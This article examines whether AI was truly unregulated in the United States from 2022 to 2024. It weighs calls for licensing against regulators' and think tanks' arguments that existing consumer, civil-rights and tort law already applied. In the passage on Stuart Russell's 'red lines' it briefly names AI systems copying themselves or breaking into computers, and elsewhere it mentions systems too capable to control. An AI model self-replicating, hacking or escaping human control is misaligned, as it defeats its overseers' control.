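# Was AI unregulated between 2022 and 2024? The claim and the legal record

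## What it means to say that AI is regulated

Regulation of artificial intelligence (AI) means the laws that limit how organisations build, sell and use AI systems, and what officials and courts do to apply those laws. Public debate about it grew considerably after OpenAI released ChatGPT, a chatbot that writes fluent text on request, on 30 November 2022. Over the next two years, campaigners, company heads, legislators and journalists often said that AI was unregulated, or that no law governed it (the "vacuum claim"). Regulators and some legal scholars replied that laws on consumer protection, discrimination, privacy and product safety applied to AI as they did to anything else a business sold or used. Others accepted that the laws existed but doubted that anyone was applying them.

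Much of this argument took place in the United States, where Congress had passed no comprehensive AI statute. Vieira and Kerr-Shaw's *No Loopholes for AI*, a memorandum for company directors from the law firm Skadden, acknowledges this but says that the law almost certainly regulates their use of AI already. Both statements can be true, because people use the word "regulated" for at least four different things.

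### Four readings of the claim

People who call AI unregulated may mean that no existing law covers it, so that a bank whose algorithm turns down a borrower escapes rules that would bind a human loan officer. They may mean that no legislature has written a law specifically for AI. They may mean that existing laws apply to AI but no regulator, prosecutor or private plaintiff enforces them. Or they may mean that AI does not need approval before release. The makers of ChatGPT did not have to satisfy an authority that it was safe before selling it, as makers of new drugs must.

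The claim that AI was unregulated can be false on one of these readings and true on another. It is logically strongest when read as a claim about coverage, because if no law of any kind applied to AI, there would also be no dedicated law, nothing to enforce and nobody to ask for approval. But AI could lack a dedicated law, enforcement or an approval process and still be covered by existing law. A lawyer who shows that the Equal Credit Opportunity Act binds an algorithmic lender has refuted the coverage claim for lending, but has not shown that anyone checks the algorithm before the bank starts using it. Each later section therefore states which readings its evidence bears on.

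The answer also depends on what counts as AI. The Massachusetts Attorney General's *Attorney General Advisory on the Application of the Commonwealth's Consumer Protection* (April 2024) notes that AI has no settled definition. The advisory, which explains how the state's existing laws bind AI companies and their customers, borrows its definition from a presidential order. It defines AI roughly as a machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions to meet objectives set by people. This definition covers both credit-scoring models and ChatGPT, which were in very different legal positions.

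### General law, dedicated law and the parties they bind

General law applies whatever technology a business uses. Examples include negligence law and the Massachusetts Consumer Protection Act, which forbids unfair or deceptive practices. The state's highest court said in 1983 that the act was meant "to grow and change with the times". Dedicated law, such as the European Union's AI Act, is written specifically for AI. General law reaches products that nobody foresaw, but a software company cannot learn from the word "unfair" how much testing is enough. Dedicated law can specify the required testing, though lawmakers may choose the wrong test.

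Regulation also differs in timing. Most American business law imposes liability after the fact: a company can sell a product without prior approval, but an agency or a victim may bring a case if it deceives or injures people. Other rules require approval before sale. Vieira and Kerr-Shaw point out, for instance, that the US Food and Drug Administration must review higher-risk medical software that uses AI before it can be sold. The threat of liability can also influence companies before they sell a product, but only to the extent that they expect someone to bring a case.

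A third distinction is between the developer, which builds an AI system, and the deployer, which uses it on customers, workers or the public. General law tends to apply more heavily to deployers, because they make the loan, reject the candidate or treat the patient. In *No new acronyms required*, a 2026 opinion article for privacy professionals, Clearwater argues that accountability has been moving further towards deployers, while policymakers prefer to let model builders move fast. The law can therefore regulate a hospital's use of a model closely while requiring fairly little of the company that trained it.

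### Who can apply the law

American enforcement is spread over several bodies, none of which Congress created with AI in mind.

- The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) polices most of the economy, though not banks, under Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act, which bans unfair or deceptive business practices. It can demand documents, seek an injunction in court, or settle through a consent order, which binds the company without an admission of liability.
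- The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) supervises lenders and other financial firms and writes rules for them. The U.S. Code also lets it sue for penalties and injunctions, and the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's *The Bureau's Enforcement Work* lists compensation for customers and bans from the market among the results it has obtained.
- The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC) investigates complaints of discrimination at work, tries to settle those it finds justified, and can sue if settlement fails. According to the EEOC's *Overview*, it litigates only a small percentage of these cases.
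- State attorneys general enforce their states' consumer laws, which mostly ban the same sort of conduct as Section 5. The National Association of Attorneys General's *Consumer Protection 101* counts injunctions, civil penalties, refunds to consumers and the loss of a business licence among the available remedies.
- Courts decide the suits that agencies and private people bring, and in doing so they settle what a broadly worded statute means for a new kind of machine.

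Section 5 is important to the AI cases and has two tests, which the FTC (2025) sets out in an outline of its powers. A practice is deceptive if it involves a material statement, omission or practice likely to mislead a consumer who is acting reasonably. It is unfair if it causes or is likely to cause substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that benefits to consumers or competition do not outweigh. Neither test mentions technology, so Section 5 applies very widely. However, a company that breaches it for the first time does not ordinarily face a civil penalty, because penalties apply mainly to breaches of an existing order or a specific FTC rule.

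### One firm and its hiring software

Suppose a firm with 200 employees buys a program that scores job applications and rejects those with low scores. A hundred men and a hundred women apply. The program passes 60 of the men and 30 of the women, though nobody at the firm or the vendor intended to disadvantage women. The vendor is the developer and the firm is the deployer.

The claim that AI operated in a legal vacuum is false if it means that no law covered AI. Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 forbids sex discrimination by most employers with at least 15 staff. It also covers disparate impact, meaning unequal effects on a protected group, even without proof of intent. A covered firm whose hiring software had such effects would have to justify the software as necessary for the job. The EEOC's *Select Issues* (2023) applied this doctrine to hiring software. Paretti, Mrkonich and Ray,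 employment lawyers who summarised the document for clients, stressed that it was nonbinding and did not address intentional discrimination. They were right, but the firm's duty comes from the 1964 Act and would exist even if the EEOC had published nothing. Title VII does not cover a firm of ten people, so its applicants would have to look to state law.

Whether an AI-specific law applied to a firm's hiring software depended on where the firm was located. Congress had passed no such law, but several states and cities had, and New York City began enforcing its audit requirement in July 2023. An identical firm elsewhere might have had no AI-specific duty.

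Enforcement is harder to judge. A rejected woman who receives a short email may not know that software made the decision. She cannot see that it passed men at twice the rate, because only the firm and perhaps the vendor have the figures. If she files a charge, the EEOC can obtain the data, and one of its commissioners can also open a charge without one from her. If the agency finds discrimination and fails to reach a settlement, it may sue or send her a right-to-sue notice, which the EEOC says allows her to file her own case. The EEOC also acknowledges that limited resources keep it from suing every employer it finds at fault. The example shows why a working statute might produce few lawsuits, but not how often such a case produced any result.

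The vacuum claim is true of approval before release. The vendor could sell the program as soon as its engineers finished it, without showing anyone that it treated men and women alike. If the vendor had advertised the program as free from bias without testing it, an attorney general could treat the advertisement as deceptive, and the Massachusetts advisory gives almost exactly this example. That case would still concern a product already on the market. If the same vendor had written software to look for tumours in scans, it might well have needed a federal review before selling it.

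### The law of the horse

The arguments of 2023 and 2024 over whether AI needed its own law often followed lines that two American lawyers had drawn in the 1990s over the internet. In *Cyberspace and the Law of the Horse*, Easterbrook (1996), a federal appeals judge, told a conference of internet lawyers that theirs was not a distinct field of law. He took the title from a former dean of the University of Chicago's law school, who was proud that it offered no course on the law of the horse. Many cases concern horse sales, horse races or people kicked by horses, but Easterbrook argued that a student who read every kicking case would still not understand torts, the general law of wrongful injury. The student would do better to study torts as a whole, including some cases about horses.

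In the talk, Easterbrook also objected to tailoring law to a technology that lawmakers did not understand, and this argument bears more directly on legislation. He thought lawyers' predictions about technology were usually wrong and said that his own knowledge of computers would be out of date within five years. Courts had not even settled when a researcher may photocopy a journal article, a technology everyone understood, so they had little hope of fitting rules to one that kept changing. On this view, legislators are most likely to make mistakes when technology is changing fastest. Easterbrook also criticized existing law, which people who cite the talk sometimes leave out. He thought copyright's rules on fair use were hopelessly vague, and he wanted clearer rules and new property rights in internet domain names.

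Lessig (1999), in *The Law of the Horse*, replied that the internet could teach something about law in general. In his account, behaviour is constrained by law, social norms, market prices and architecture, which is the way the physical world is built. Online, the architecture is code. His example was a ban on selling pornography to children, which works tolerably well in shops, where the seller can see that a customer is a child, but did not work online in 1999 because websites could not see their visitors. When code displaces a value that the law used to protect, the law may have to respond, either by changing its own rules or by pushing programmers to change their code. Lessig did not ask for a new statute in every case. For junk email, he suggested either the old law of trespass or a new labelling requirement.

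The same choice arises with AI in American lending. Creditors must give people specific reasons for refusing them credit, but some models produce a score that nobody can easily explain. In a September 2023 circular, the CFPB said that this duty applies whatever model the lender uses. The general law did not change and the code had to conform to it, which is one of the two responses Lessig described. Easterbrook presumably would not have objected either.

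The internet's later history partly supports each side. Atkinson and Morrison (2024), in *Unsettled Law*, observe that courts kept applying ordinary tort, contract and property law online, while Congress also passed special statutes. Two of the four statutes they name, on computer fraud and on electronic communications, date from 1986, ten years before Easterbrook spoke, so the list is weaker evidence of a change of course than it looks. Their better point is that where lawmakers left the internet to general law, little regulation of social media, facial recognition or the collection of personal data followed. They compare generative AI, which produces text and images, with the car, which eventually needed speed limits and inspections that no law of horses supplied. They recommend no particular statute, but they would rather lawmakers acted too early than too late.

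Dickinson (2026), in *Law Proofing the Future*, agrees with Easterbrook and also worries that large technology companies are well placed to shape new rules and then use them for protection. He counts more than 150 federal AI bills in the 118th Congress (2023–24). Huddleston (2025), in *Is AI a Horse or a Zebra*, would keep specialised law on AI and speech for questions that are truly new or that existing law handles badly. *Distinguishing Predictive and Generative AI in Regulation* (2025) summarises the opposing view that generative AI brings risks that existing regimes are poorly equipped to handle and that require new laws and institutions.

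*Adversarial Machine Learning and Cybersecurity* (Musser, Spring and colleagues, 2023) reports on a workshop in July 2022, before ChatGPT appeared, at which lawyers, officials and engineers discussed attacks on AI systems. Most participants saw no need yet to amend anti-hacking law, but wanted agencies to clarify how the rules they already enforced applied to AI.

These disagreements are about what the law should be, whereas the vacuum claim is about what the law was. Dickinson can agree with a campaigner that Congress passed no comprehensive AI statute, but approve of that outcome.

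### Timeline, November 2022 to December 2024

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 30 November 2022 | OpenAI releases ChatGPT |
| 14 March 2023 | OpenAI releases GPT-4 |
| 22 March 2023 | The Future of Life Institute publishes an open letter calling for a pause in AI development |
| 31 March 2023 | Italy's data protection authority announces a temporary block on ChatGPT |
| 25 April 2023 | Four US agencies issue a joint statement on automated systems |
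| 16 May 2023 | OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, testifies before a US Senate subcommittee |
| 18 May 2023 | The EEOC publishes its document on hiring software |
| 5 July 2023 | New York City begins enforcing its law on automated hiring tools |
| 19 September 2023 | The CFPB publishes its circular on credit refusals |
| 30 October 2023 | President Biden signs Executive Order 14110 on AI |
| 1–2 November 2023 | Britain hosts the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park |
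| 16 April 2024 | The Massachusetts Attorney General issues the advisory on AI |
| 17 May 2024 | Colorado's governor signs the Colorado AI Act |
| 1 August 2024 | The EU's AI Act enters into force |
| 25 September 2024 | The FTC announces Operation AI Comply |
| 29 September 2024 | California's governor vetoes the AI safety bill SB 1047 |
| 20 December 2024 | Italy's data protection authority announces a €15 million fine against OpenAI |

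## The case that AI was unregulated

Sam Altman, chief executive of OpenAI, the company that had released ChatGPT, was one of the most prominent people to ask for new rules in 2023. Testifying before a Senate Judiciary subcommittee on 16 May, he called government intervention "critical to mitigate the risks of increasingly powerful models" (Hendrix 2023, *Transcript*). He suggested licensing and testing requirements for models above some threshold of capability. When Senator John Kennedy later asked what rules he would write, Altman proposed a new agency that would license any effort above a certain scale of capability and could revoke the licence.

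Altman based his case for a licence on the stronger systems to come, because he thought the benefits of the tools OpenAI had already released vastly outweighed their risks. He said OpenAI had spent over six months testing GPT-4 before releasing it, though no American law required this. He thought the law should require approval before release, but his opening statement did not suggest that ChatGPT was exempt from existing law.

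The senators mostly complained that Congress had passed no law for AI. Richard Blumenthal, who chaired the hearing, opened it with a clone of his voice reading a ChatGPT text about technology that "outpaces regulation". He then said himself that Congress had failed to act in time on social media and had to act on AI before its risks became real. He wanted companies to test their systems, disclose known risks and give independent researchers access. Dick Durbin said that the Senate was created to slow things down and that government would have to scramble to keep up. Neither senator claimed in these opening remarks that AI escaped all law. Some of the harms Blumenthal listed, such as housing discrimination and fraud, were illegal whatever tool the offender used.

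The senators' choice of subject also made the claim that AI was unregulated seem stronger. Last Week in AI's *Decoding the Discussion* noted that they concentrated on generative AI and that only a few speakers brought up discrimination by algorithms. The senators therefore said little about the uses of AI that existing law covered best. Christina Montgomery of IBM, who testified beside Altman, wanted Congress to regulate particular uses of AI rather than the technology itself.

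### Russell and Tegmark

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, went further than Altman. In a speech in London on 12 September 2023, he said that the United States and Britain had "no red lines whatsoever" (Taylor, 2023, *Spies, scientists, defense officials, and tech founders can't agree*). He meant bans on specific behaviour, such as an AI system copying itself or breaking into a computer. He proposed that any system that crossed a red line come off the market at once and that its developer pay a tenth of its annual revenue. Russell acknowledged that China already had rules for generative AI, so his complaint was about the lack of dedicated AI law. Hacking was already a crime for the person who did it, but his proposal would also hold developers responsible for what their systems did.

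Max Tegmark, a physicist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), gave the fullest written version of this case. He is president of the Future of Life Institute, the non-profit behind the pause letter of March 2023. On 24 October 2023 he addressed the AI Insight Forum, a series of meetings that the Senate majority leader, Chuck Schumer, convened to inform senators about AI. *Written Statement of Dr. Max Tegmark to the AI Insight Forum* (Tegmark, 2023) asked for independent audits and a licence before anyone deployed a highly capable general-purpose model, or a narrower system in a high-risk setting such as critical infrastructure. The developer would have to prove that the system was fit for use, and systems too capable for people to control would get no licence until adequate safeguards existed. Tegmark also wanted companies to register large training runs, and a central federal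 authority to oversee general-purpose models.

Tegmark's statement does not use the word "unregulated." He conceded that existing frameworks for narrow AI in finance, healthcare, education or employment might be sufficient in many cases or need only minor changes. He thought the gap lay in general-purpose models, which cut across the jurisdictions of several agencies. One of his recommendations does raise a doubt about coverage, because he asked Congress to clarify that Section 230, the 1996 provision that protects websites from liability for what their users post, does not protect AI companies from liability for what their systems write.

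He was less careful in interviews. Slashdot's *Humanity At Risk From AI 'Race To the Bottom'* quotes him telling *The Guardian* in October 2023 that AI development was "reckless and unchecked". MIT News reports that he went further with the broadcaster CNBC, saying AI was the only American industry that was "completely unregulated" and had no safety standards. The notice is undated but was online by November 2025, so the remark may well be a later repetition and is poor evidence of how people talked in 2023. Taken alone, "completely unregulated" means that no law applied. But he also mentioned safety standards, and he told a CNBC podcast, also reported by MIT News, that he wanted basic standards "before people can sell powerful AI systems". Both comments suggest he meant something narrower.

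Dean Ball, a former White House adviser who helped write the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, debated Tegmark in late 2025 (transcript in The Cognitive Revolution's *Superintelligence*). Tegmark said that America had no binding regulations on AI "for anything", and Ball answered that there were many. Tegmark then said that no binding regulation prevented anyone from launching a model, and that companies were liable afterwards. His first claim was false, but Ball did not dispute that AI models could be released without prior approval.

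### From other dangerous products to AI

The argument starts from industries in which a company must satisfy a regulator before selling its product. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approves medicines, for example, and the Federal Aviation Administration certifies airliners. In Semafor's *Author of 'pause AI' letter reflects on its impact* (September 2023), Tegmark said that biotech firms cannot put their latest drugs straight onto supermarket shelves. In the debate with Ball he added the example of nuclear reactors, saying that a company must calculate that a meltdown is less likely than once in 10,000 years before it may start building.

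Some of his examples were wrong. He listed cars among the products whose makers must convince independent scientists before sale, but American carmakers certify their own vehicles against federal standards, and no agency approves a model in advance. He also said that thalidomide, a drug for morning sickness, had harmed more than 100,000 American babies. The worldwide toll was probably nearer 10,000, and few of those births were in the United States because the FDA had refused to approve the drug. That refusal supports his argument better than the history he gave.

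A larger weakness is that most industries have never needed approval for their products. Ladders, furniture and spreadsheets reach American shops without it, and Ball pointed out that the law does not license computers or transistors either, though all of these have surely contributed to deaths. The analogy works only if AI belongs with drugs and reactors, which depends on how dangerous the models are or will soon become, and knowledge of the law cannot settle that.

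General-purpose models needed no such approval, but defenders of existing law reply that people can sue a company that injures them. Ball thinks this is how the United States normally handles technology: companies build something, courts deal with the harm it does, and standards follow once people have experience of it. Tegmark agrees that this worked for cars and even for fire, but objects that it requires society to survive its mistakes. Nobody may buy a hydrogen bomb and leave the courts to deal with the damage, and he thinks society would get no second attempt with a sufficiently powerful AI system.

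The two men partly agree about very large harms. Ball imagined a pandemic that someone created with the help of an OpenAI model, causing $100 trillion in damage. A court could bankrupt OpenAI and the victims would still get almost nothing. A company that can lose no more than it owns also has too little reason to guard against a loss many times that size. Ball accepted that such risks are a classic reason for government to act in advance, but he would act elsewhere, for instance by requiring companies that sell custom-made DNA to screen orders for dangerous sequences. He also said that OpenAI's o1 model, released in September 2024, had raised his estimate of the biological and cyber risks. The case on this point was stronger at the end of the period than when Altman testified.

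Other harms are too diffuse for a lawsuit. Gary Marcus, a psychologist who testified beside Altman, warned of persuasive lies on an unprecedented scale and of damage to democracy. In his statement, Tegmark argued that social media algorithms had polarised the public and damaged mental health. A voter in a worse-informed country has no obvious claim against anyone, and a person who loses a few dollars to a misleading chatbot will not hire a lawyer. Consumer agencies exist partly to bring cases over small losses like that, so the argument is stronger for political harms than for small financial ones.

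The remaining argument concerns the agencies' competence. Marc Rotenberg, a lawyer who runs a think tank on AI policy, told Democracy Now! two days after the Altman hearing that government lacked the expertise for such rapid change. Russell told senators in July that the billions flowing into private AI were themselves an obstacle to regulation, according to FedScoop's *Billions flooding into private AI creation poses regulatory challenge, lawmakers told* (2023). This argument is about enforcement, but it is also a problem for people who want licences, because an agency too inexperienced to investigate a chatbot might be no better at approving one. Tegmark would put the burden of proof on the developer, so that officials judge the company's evidence and need not find every danger themselves. That would reduce the problem, but officials would still have to recognise bad evidence.

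A licensing rule also has to define which models it covers. Blumenthal and Senator Josh Hawley published a one-page framework in September 2023 that would make developers of "sophisticated" general-purpose models register with a new agency. Understanding AI's *Regulating AI won't be easy* argued that any threshold would cause problems. A fixed one would eventually cover small projects as computing became cheaper, while one that rose with the best models would allow unlicensed systems only a couple of years behind them. Ball expects established industries to use a licensing agency to block AI that competes with them. These are reasons to doubt licensing as a remedy, but they don't refute the observation that no approval process existed.

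### The sandwich shop

In the London speech of 12 September 2023, Russell also said that "even sandwiches are much more regulated than AI systems". This is the earliest known dated use of the comparison, though someone may have made it before him. He repeated it on 24 October, when he and 22 other experts, including the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, published policy proposals ahead of the Bletchley summit. A news report reposted by Message of Wisdom (2023) quotes him as saying there were "more regulations on sandwich shops than there are on AI companies".

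Two years later, Tegmark was using the food comparison against Ball, by then about superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. In September 2026 he was still asking for an "FDA for AI" (Cirrone, 2026, *MIT professor says AI risks are uniting Bernie Sanders, Steve Bannon*). In October, the president of Microsoft, one of the largest companies in the industry, said AI was less regulated than a carton of milk (Dent, 2026, *Microsoft's president says AI is less regulated than a carton of milk*).

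Russell's October version is hard to defend as a literal count of rules, because an AI company is subject to employment, tax, privacy and consumer law like any other business. It makes more sense as a comparison of what a shop and an AI company must do before they open. In most of the United States, a shop owner must submit kitchen plans to the local or state health department, apply for a permit and pass an inspection. The table compares these duties with those of a company that offered a general-purpose model to the American public in 2023.

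| | Sandwich shop | General-purpose AI model |
|---|---|---|
| Permission to open | Permit from the health department | None |
| Check before opening | Inspection of the kitchen | None, apart from tests the developer chose to run |
| New product | No approval for a new sandwich | No approval for a new model |
| Rules while trading | Cold storage, hand washing, keeping sick staff away from food | No comparable technical rules for the model |
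| Visits by officials | Routine, often unannounced | None |
| Immediate danger | Inspector can close the shop | No official with an equivalent power over models |
| False advertising | Section 5 and state consumer law | Section 5 and state consumer law |
| Injury to a customer | Negligence and product liability | Negligence, and product liability if a court treats the software as a product |

The comparison holds for the permit, the inspections and the power to close the business. But it is partly an American comparison, and Russell was speaking to a London audience. In England the owner of a food shop only has to register with the local council at least 28 days before trading, the council cannot refuse, and the first inspection usually comes after opening.

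The claim that AI was unregulated fails for consumer and liability law, which apply to both AI developers and the businesses that use their products. If a sandwich shop's ordering chatbot wrongly tells a customer with an allergy that a sandwich contains no nuts, the customer could sue the shop for negligence, as if an employee had given the answer, and might also try to sue the chatbot's developer. An attorney general could also act against either company for making untested advertising claims.

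The permit also covers the premises, not the recipes. A shop can sell a new sandwich without further approval, whereas a drug company needs approval for each new drug. Sandwich shops are therefore a precedent for something like Altman's agency, which would license developers and could withdraw the licence, but a weaker one for an "FDA for AI", which would have to judge each powerful model before its release.

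Ball replied that America probably over-regulates sandwiches, and that it regulates the restaurant but not the computers that help get the ham there. By this analogy, an AI model is one of the computers, and the law should bind the business that uses it. This works well for the example of the chatbot and the nuts, because the shop can test the answers before customers rely on them. It works less well when someone at home asks a general-purpose model for help making a pathogen, because no shop, bank or hospital stands between the developer and the user.

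## The case that existing law already governed AI

On 5 April 2023, six weeks before Altman testified, FTC commissioner Alvaro Bedoya told a conference of privacy professionals in Washington that there was "a very powerful myth out there that AI is unregulated". According to MediaPost's *FTC Commissioner Challenges 'Myth' That Artificial Intelligence Is Unregulated*, he thought the myth appealed to people because they could not see how old laws would apply to mysterious new technology. Grande (2023), in *AI May Be New But It's Not Unregulated, FTC's Bedoya Says*, reported him as saying that the technology's unpredictability did not excuse companies from their duties to consumers.

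People with different aims rejected the claim that AI was unregulated. Regulators wanted companies to obey existing laws, while trade groups and free-market think tanks didn't want Congress to add new ones. Some lawyers agreed that existing laws applied but asked why they had had so little effect.

### The regulators' answer

Bedoya argued that Section 5 covers companies that make, sell or use AI, as do civil rights laws such as the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and the Fair Housing Act, Duball (2023) reported in *IAPP GPS 2023*. He said a company could not defend itself by calling its product an untestable black box, because the FTC had often sued over failures to guard against foreseeable risks and had not responded well to that excuse. He had heard similar arguments from companies that said the rules for taxis or hotels could not apply to them because they were technology firms.

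Bedoya did not think that existing laws made AI easy to police. Fox News' *AI's ability to learn poses challenge to regulators, companies* quotes him saying that consumer protection authorities had "never reckoned with" the combination of the models' unpredictability and their developers' own statements about them. He also called it a mistake for OpenAI to leave the model's size, hardware and training data out of its report on GPT-4, but no American law required the company to publish these details.

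Later that month the heads of four agencies made the same argument together. Chopra, Clarke and colleagues, in *Joint Statement on Enforcement Efforts Against Discrimination and Bias in Automated Systems*, wrote on 25 April that "existing legal authorities apply to the use of automated systems" just as they apply to other practices. They led the CFPB, the Justice Department's Civil Rights Division, the EEOC and the FTC, and they described what each agency had already done:

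- The CFPB had published a circular telling lenders that they could not defend an unexplained refusal by saying that their model was too complex, opaque or new.
- The Civil Rights Division had filed a brief in a housing case, arguing that the Fair Housing Act applied to software that screens tenants.
- The EEOC had explained how disability law applied to hiring software.
- The FTC had published a report on AI and online harms, warned companies about biased tools and unproven advertising, and made some firms destroy algorithms trained on data they should not have collected.

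"There is no AI exemption to the laws on the books," FTC chair Lina Khan said in the CFPB's press release that day. She meant competition law as well as consumer protection law. In October, Mintz (2023) reported her concern that generative AI could strengthen the firms that already controlled cloud services and computing power.

The joint statement is good evidence that existing law covered AI, since the officials who would have to bring the cases said publicly that they had the power to. It is much weaker evidence that agencies enforced that law. Of the acts it lists, only the FTC's destruction orders forced a particular company to do something, and a note at the end describes the statement as informational and unenforceable. The statement is also narrower than the quotations suggest. It is about discrimination, and most of its examples concern software that helps lenders, landlords or employers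 make decisions about people. Little in it applied to GPT-4 beyond the FTC's warnings about advertising and risk assessment. In April 2024 the Justice Department announced that five cabinet departments, including Education, Housing and Labor, had joined the pledge, which gave them no new powers.

### Opponents of new rules

People who agreed with Khan about very little else also used the regulators' argument. In *What does the rise of Artificial Intelligence mean for how Americans learn*, the conservative campaign group Americans for Prosperity cited the joint statement to rebut those who called AI a wild west.

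Adam Thierer, an analyst at the free-market R Street Institute, made the argument in more detail in June 2023. He listed what federal agencies were doing about AI in R Street's *The Most Important Principle for AI Regulation* and, with an extra entry for the CFPB, on the blog Technology Liberation Front. He also listed doctrines that judges could apply, including negligence, product liability and breach of warranty. He thought the worst mistaken assumption in the debate was that AI was "completely ungoverned." America had never had a Federal Computer Commission, he pointed out, but it would be silly to say that computers were therefore lawless. The federal government already had 2.1 million employees and 434 agencies and departments, and he wanted policymakers to find out whether existing regulation worked before they added more.

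In the same R Street Institute post, Thierer quotes with approval a congressman's remark that American technology had flourished "in a largely unregulated environment". This seems to conflict with his heading that many agencies were already regulating AI extensively. The two are consistent if he meant that general law had always bound technology companies, while dedicated laws and requirements for approval before release mostly had not. But many people who called AI unregulated meant the same thing. Thierer was closer to Russell on the facts than either man's rhetoric suggests, and they disagreed mainly about whether the situation was good.

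NetChoice, a trade association for large technology companies, made the argument in a single page that matches five kinds of harm with existing remedies. It assigns bias in hiring, lending and housing to the EEOC and state offices. It assigns deceptive marketing to the FTC and financial regulators, stolen intellectual property to copyright suits, and deepfakes and defamation to civil suits and state laws on revenge porn. The fifth pairing fails because it assigns biased policing and sentencing to the U.S. Sentencing Commission, which writes guidelines for federal judges and has no authority over police forces.

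In *Testimony of Carl Szabo* (2024), NetChoice's counsel told a House subcommittee that "hundreds of laws" governed AI, but added that he did not mean current law perfectly addressed every conceivable harm. Thierer also allowed that lawmakers might need to fill gaps later. By 2026 NetChoice was arguing against state AI laws on the grounds that existing law already covered AI. In *Senate Hearing 118-154*, a senator responded to colleagues who thought existing laws were enough. The senator agreed that there were laws against unfair competition but still promised new "enforceable safeguards."

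### What Thierer's inventory counted

Thierer sensibly proposed checking whether existing regulation was working, but a list of agency activity cannot show whether it was. The table separates the entries that bound a particular company from descriptions, advice and promises.

| Entry in the inventory | What it was | Did it bind a company? |
|---|---|---|
| AI Risk Management Framework, National Institute of Standards and Technology, January 2023 | Voluntary guide | No |
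| FDA review of medical devices that use AI | Approval before sale | Yes |
| FDA proceeding on AI devices | Policy in preparation | No |
| Driverless car guidelines, National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, from 2016 | Voluntary guidance | No |
| Recall of Tesla's driving software, February 2023 | Recall affecting over 300,000 cars | Yes |
| Consumer Product Safety Commission report, 2021 | Account of the agency's powers | No |
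| Testimony by the chairman of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), April 2023 | Statement of intent | No |
| FTC blog posts | Warnings | No |
| EEOC document on hiring software, May 2023 | Guidance | No |
| CFPB statement on lending algorithms | Guidance | No |
| CFPB report on chatbots in finance | Report | No |
| Joint statement, April 2023 | Pledge | No |

Only two of the twelve entries were binding. Both came from agencies with power over physical products, and neither concerned a general-purpose model. Even the recall was less of an order than Thierer suggested, because the highway agency requested it and Tesla agreed while disputing the agency's analysis. The SEC acted on its chairman's intentions by proposing a rule in July 2023, but withdrew the proposal in June 2025.

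This count is a little unfair to Thierer. He was answering the claim that AI was completely ungoverned, and one binding entry is enough to refute that. The guidance also explained statutes that bound companies with or without it. Matt Scherer of the Center for Democracy and Technology, who used to represent employers, told Law360 that businesses consult informal guidance when writing policies. Thierer also left out the FTC's destruction orders, which were better evidence for his case than most of what he included.

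The removal of agency guidance in 2025 is a bigger problem for the method. After the change of administration in January, the EEOC removed its documents on AI in hiring, and the Labor Department removed several of its own, according to Cooley's *Gone but Not Forgotten* (2025). In May the CFPB withdrew 67 guidance documents while it reviewed them, according to the SBA Office of Advocacy's *CFPB Withdraws 67 Interpretive Rules, Policy Statements, and Advisory Opinions*. The list in PYMNTS's *CFPB Halts Enforcement of 67 Guidance Documents Pending Review* includes the circular on complex algorithms that the joint statement had relied on.

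The federal statutes covered as much in 2025 as in 2023. Cooley advised employers that Title VII and the disability laws still applied to their software, and NCLC's *Consumer Financial Protection Act* notes that the CFPB did not dispute the content of what it withdrew. Thierer's inventory would still have been shorter in 2025, because a list of this kind mostly measures how interested officials are in AI at the time.

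### Whether the common law is enough

Dickinson relies mainly on the common law, the body of rules that judges develop by deciding disputes, and his case does not depend on the interest of officials. He describes his article as a defence of doing less.

Dickinson illustrates the argument with defamation. ChatGPT falsely stated that Brian Hood, an Australian mayor, had gone to prison for bribery. No person wrote that sentence, but American defamation law has never required a human author. A defendant can be liable for publishing a false and damaging statement with enough fault, usually at least negligence. Dickinson cites a 1983 Georgia case over a telephone directory that misprinted a repair shop's slogan, "Get it in gear", as "Get it in rear". By the same reasoning, an AI company would be liable if a better design would have prevented the false statement, or if it learned of the statement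 and could have corrected it but kept publishing it.

Physical injury is harder, as Dickinson admits. Suppose a self-driving car swerves to avoid an obstacle that does not exist and hits another vehicle. The cause might be a programming choice, poor training data or an interaction between subsystems, and the injured driver may be unable to prove which. He offers several answers from existing doctrine:

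- A court could leave the loss where it falls, since a person who cannot prove a wrong has no claim, and rely on private insurance.
- It could impose strict liability, which makes the manufacturer pay without proof of carelessness.
- It could apply *res ipsa loquitur*, a doctrine that presumes carelessness when an accident is of a kind that ordinarily happens only through carelessness. A federal court let a case over sudden acceleration in Toyota cars go ahead although the plaintiff's expert could not identify the specific software bug.
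- It could judge an AI system against the average harm that humans and other AI systems cause at the same task.

These answers contradict one another. Under the first, the injured driver gets nothing, and under the second, the manufacturer pays. A court that chose strict liability for AI would be making new law, even if it drew on existing doctrine. Dickinson shows convincingly that judges can deal with AI, but a company in 2023 could not have learned from his list what it would owe. Courts also could not answer most of these questions until somebody was injured and sued.

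Dickinson's history of the elevator supports his argument only in part. Courts applied ordinary negligence law to elevators from the start, and a 1905 treatise shows that they did so competently. Legislatures still added rules on ropes, brakes and operators, some of them silly. For example, Minnesota required licensed attendants only in cities of more than 50,000 people. Dickinson treats these statutes as a warning, but some of them also required safety clutches, and most American states still inspect elevators.

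### AI as a faulty product

*The Fallacy of AI Functionality* (Raji, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) argued, before ChatGPT appeared, that lawyers were treating AI as a harder problem than it was. Much of the debate assumed that the systems worked and asked whether they were fair or explainable. From a database of more than 800 reported incidents, the researchers selected 283 in which the technology itself had failed and sorted them by cause. Some systems attempted impossible tasks, such as reading criminality from a face. Others had engineering faults, broke down after release or never did what the seller claimed. Michigan's system for detecting benefit fraud wrongly accused more than 20,000 people. One of them, Brian Russell, went bankrupt, and the state took two years to clear him.

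Existing law already covers products that do not do what their sellers claim. "The Fallacy of AI Functionality", a 2022 paper, argued that "Where AI doesn't work, suddenly regulatory authority is easy to find." The FTC can act on a misleading claim without proving that the seller meant to deceive or that anyone believed it. Warranty law gives a buyer a claim if goods are unfit for their ordinary purpose. Discrimination cases are also simpler when the AI doesn't work, because an employer cannot easily defend a test with unequal effects if the test predicts nothing.

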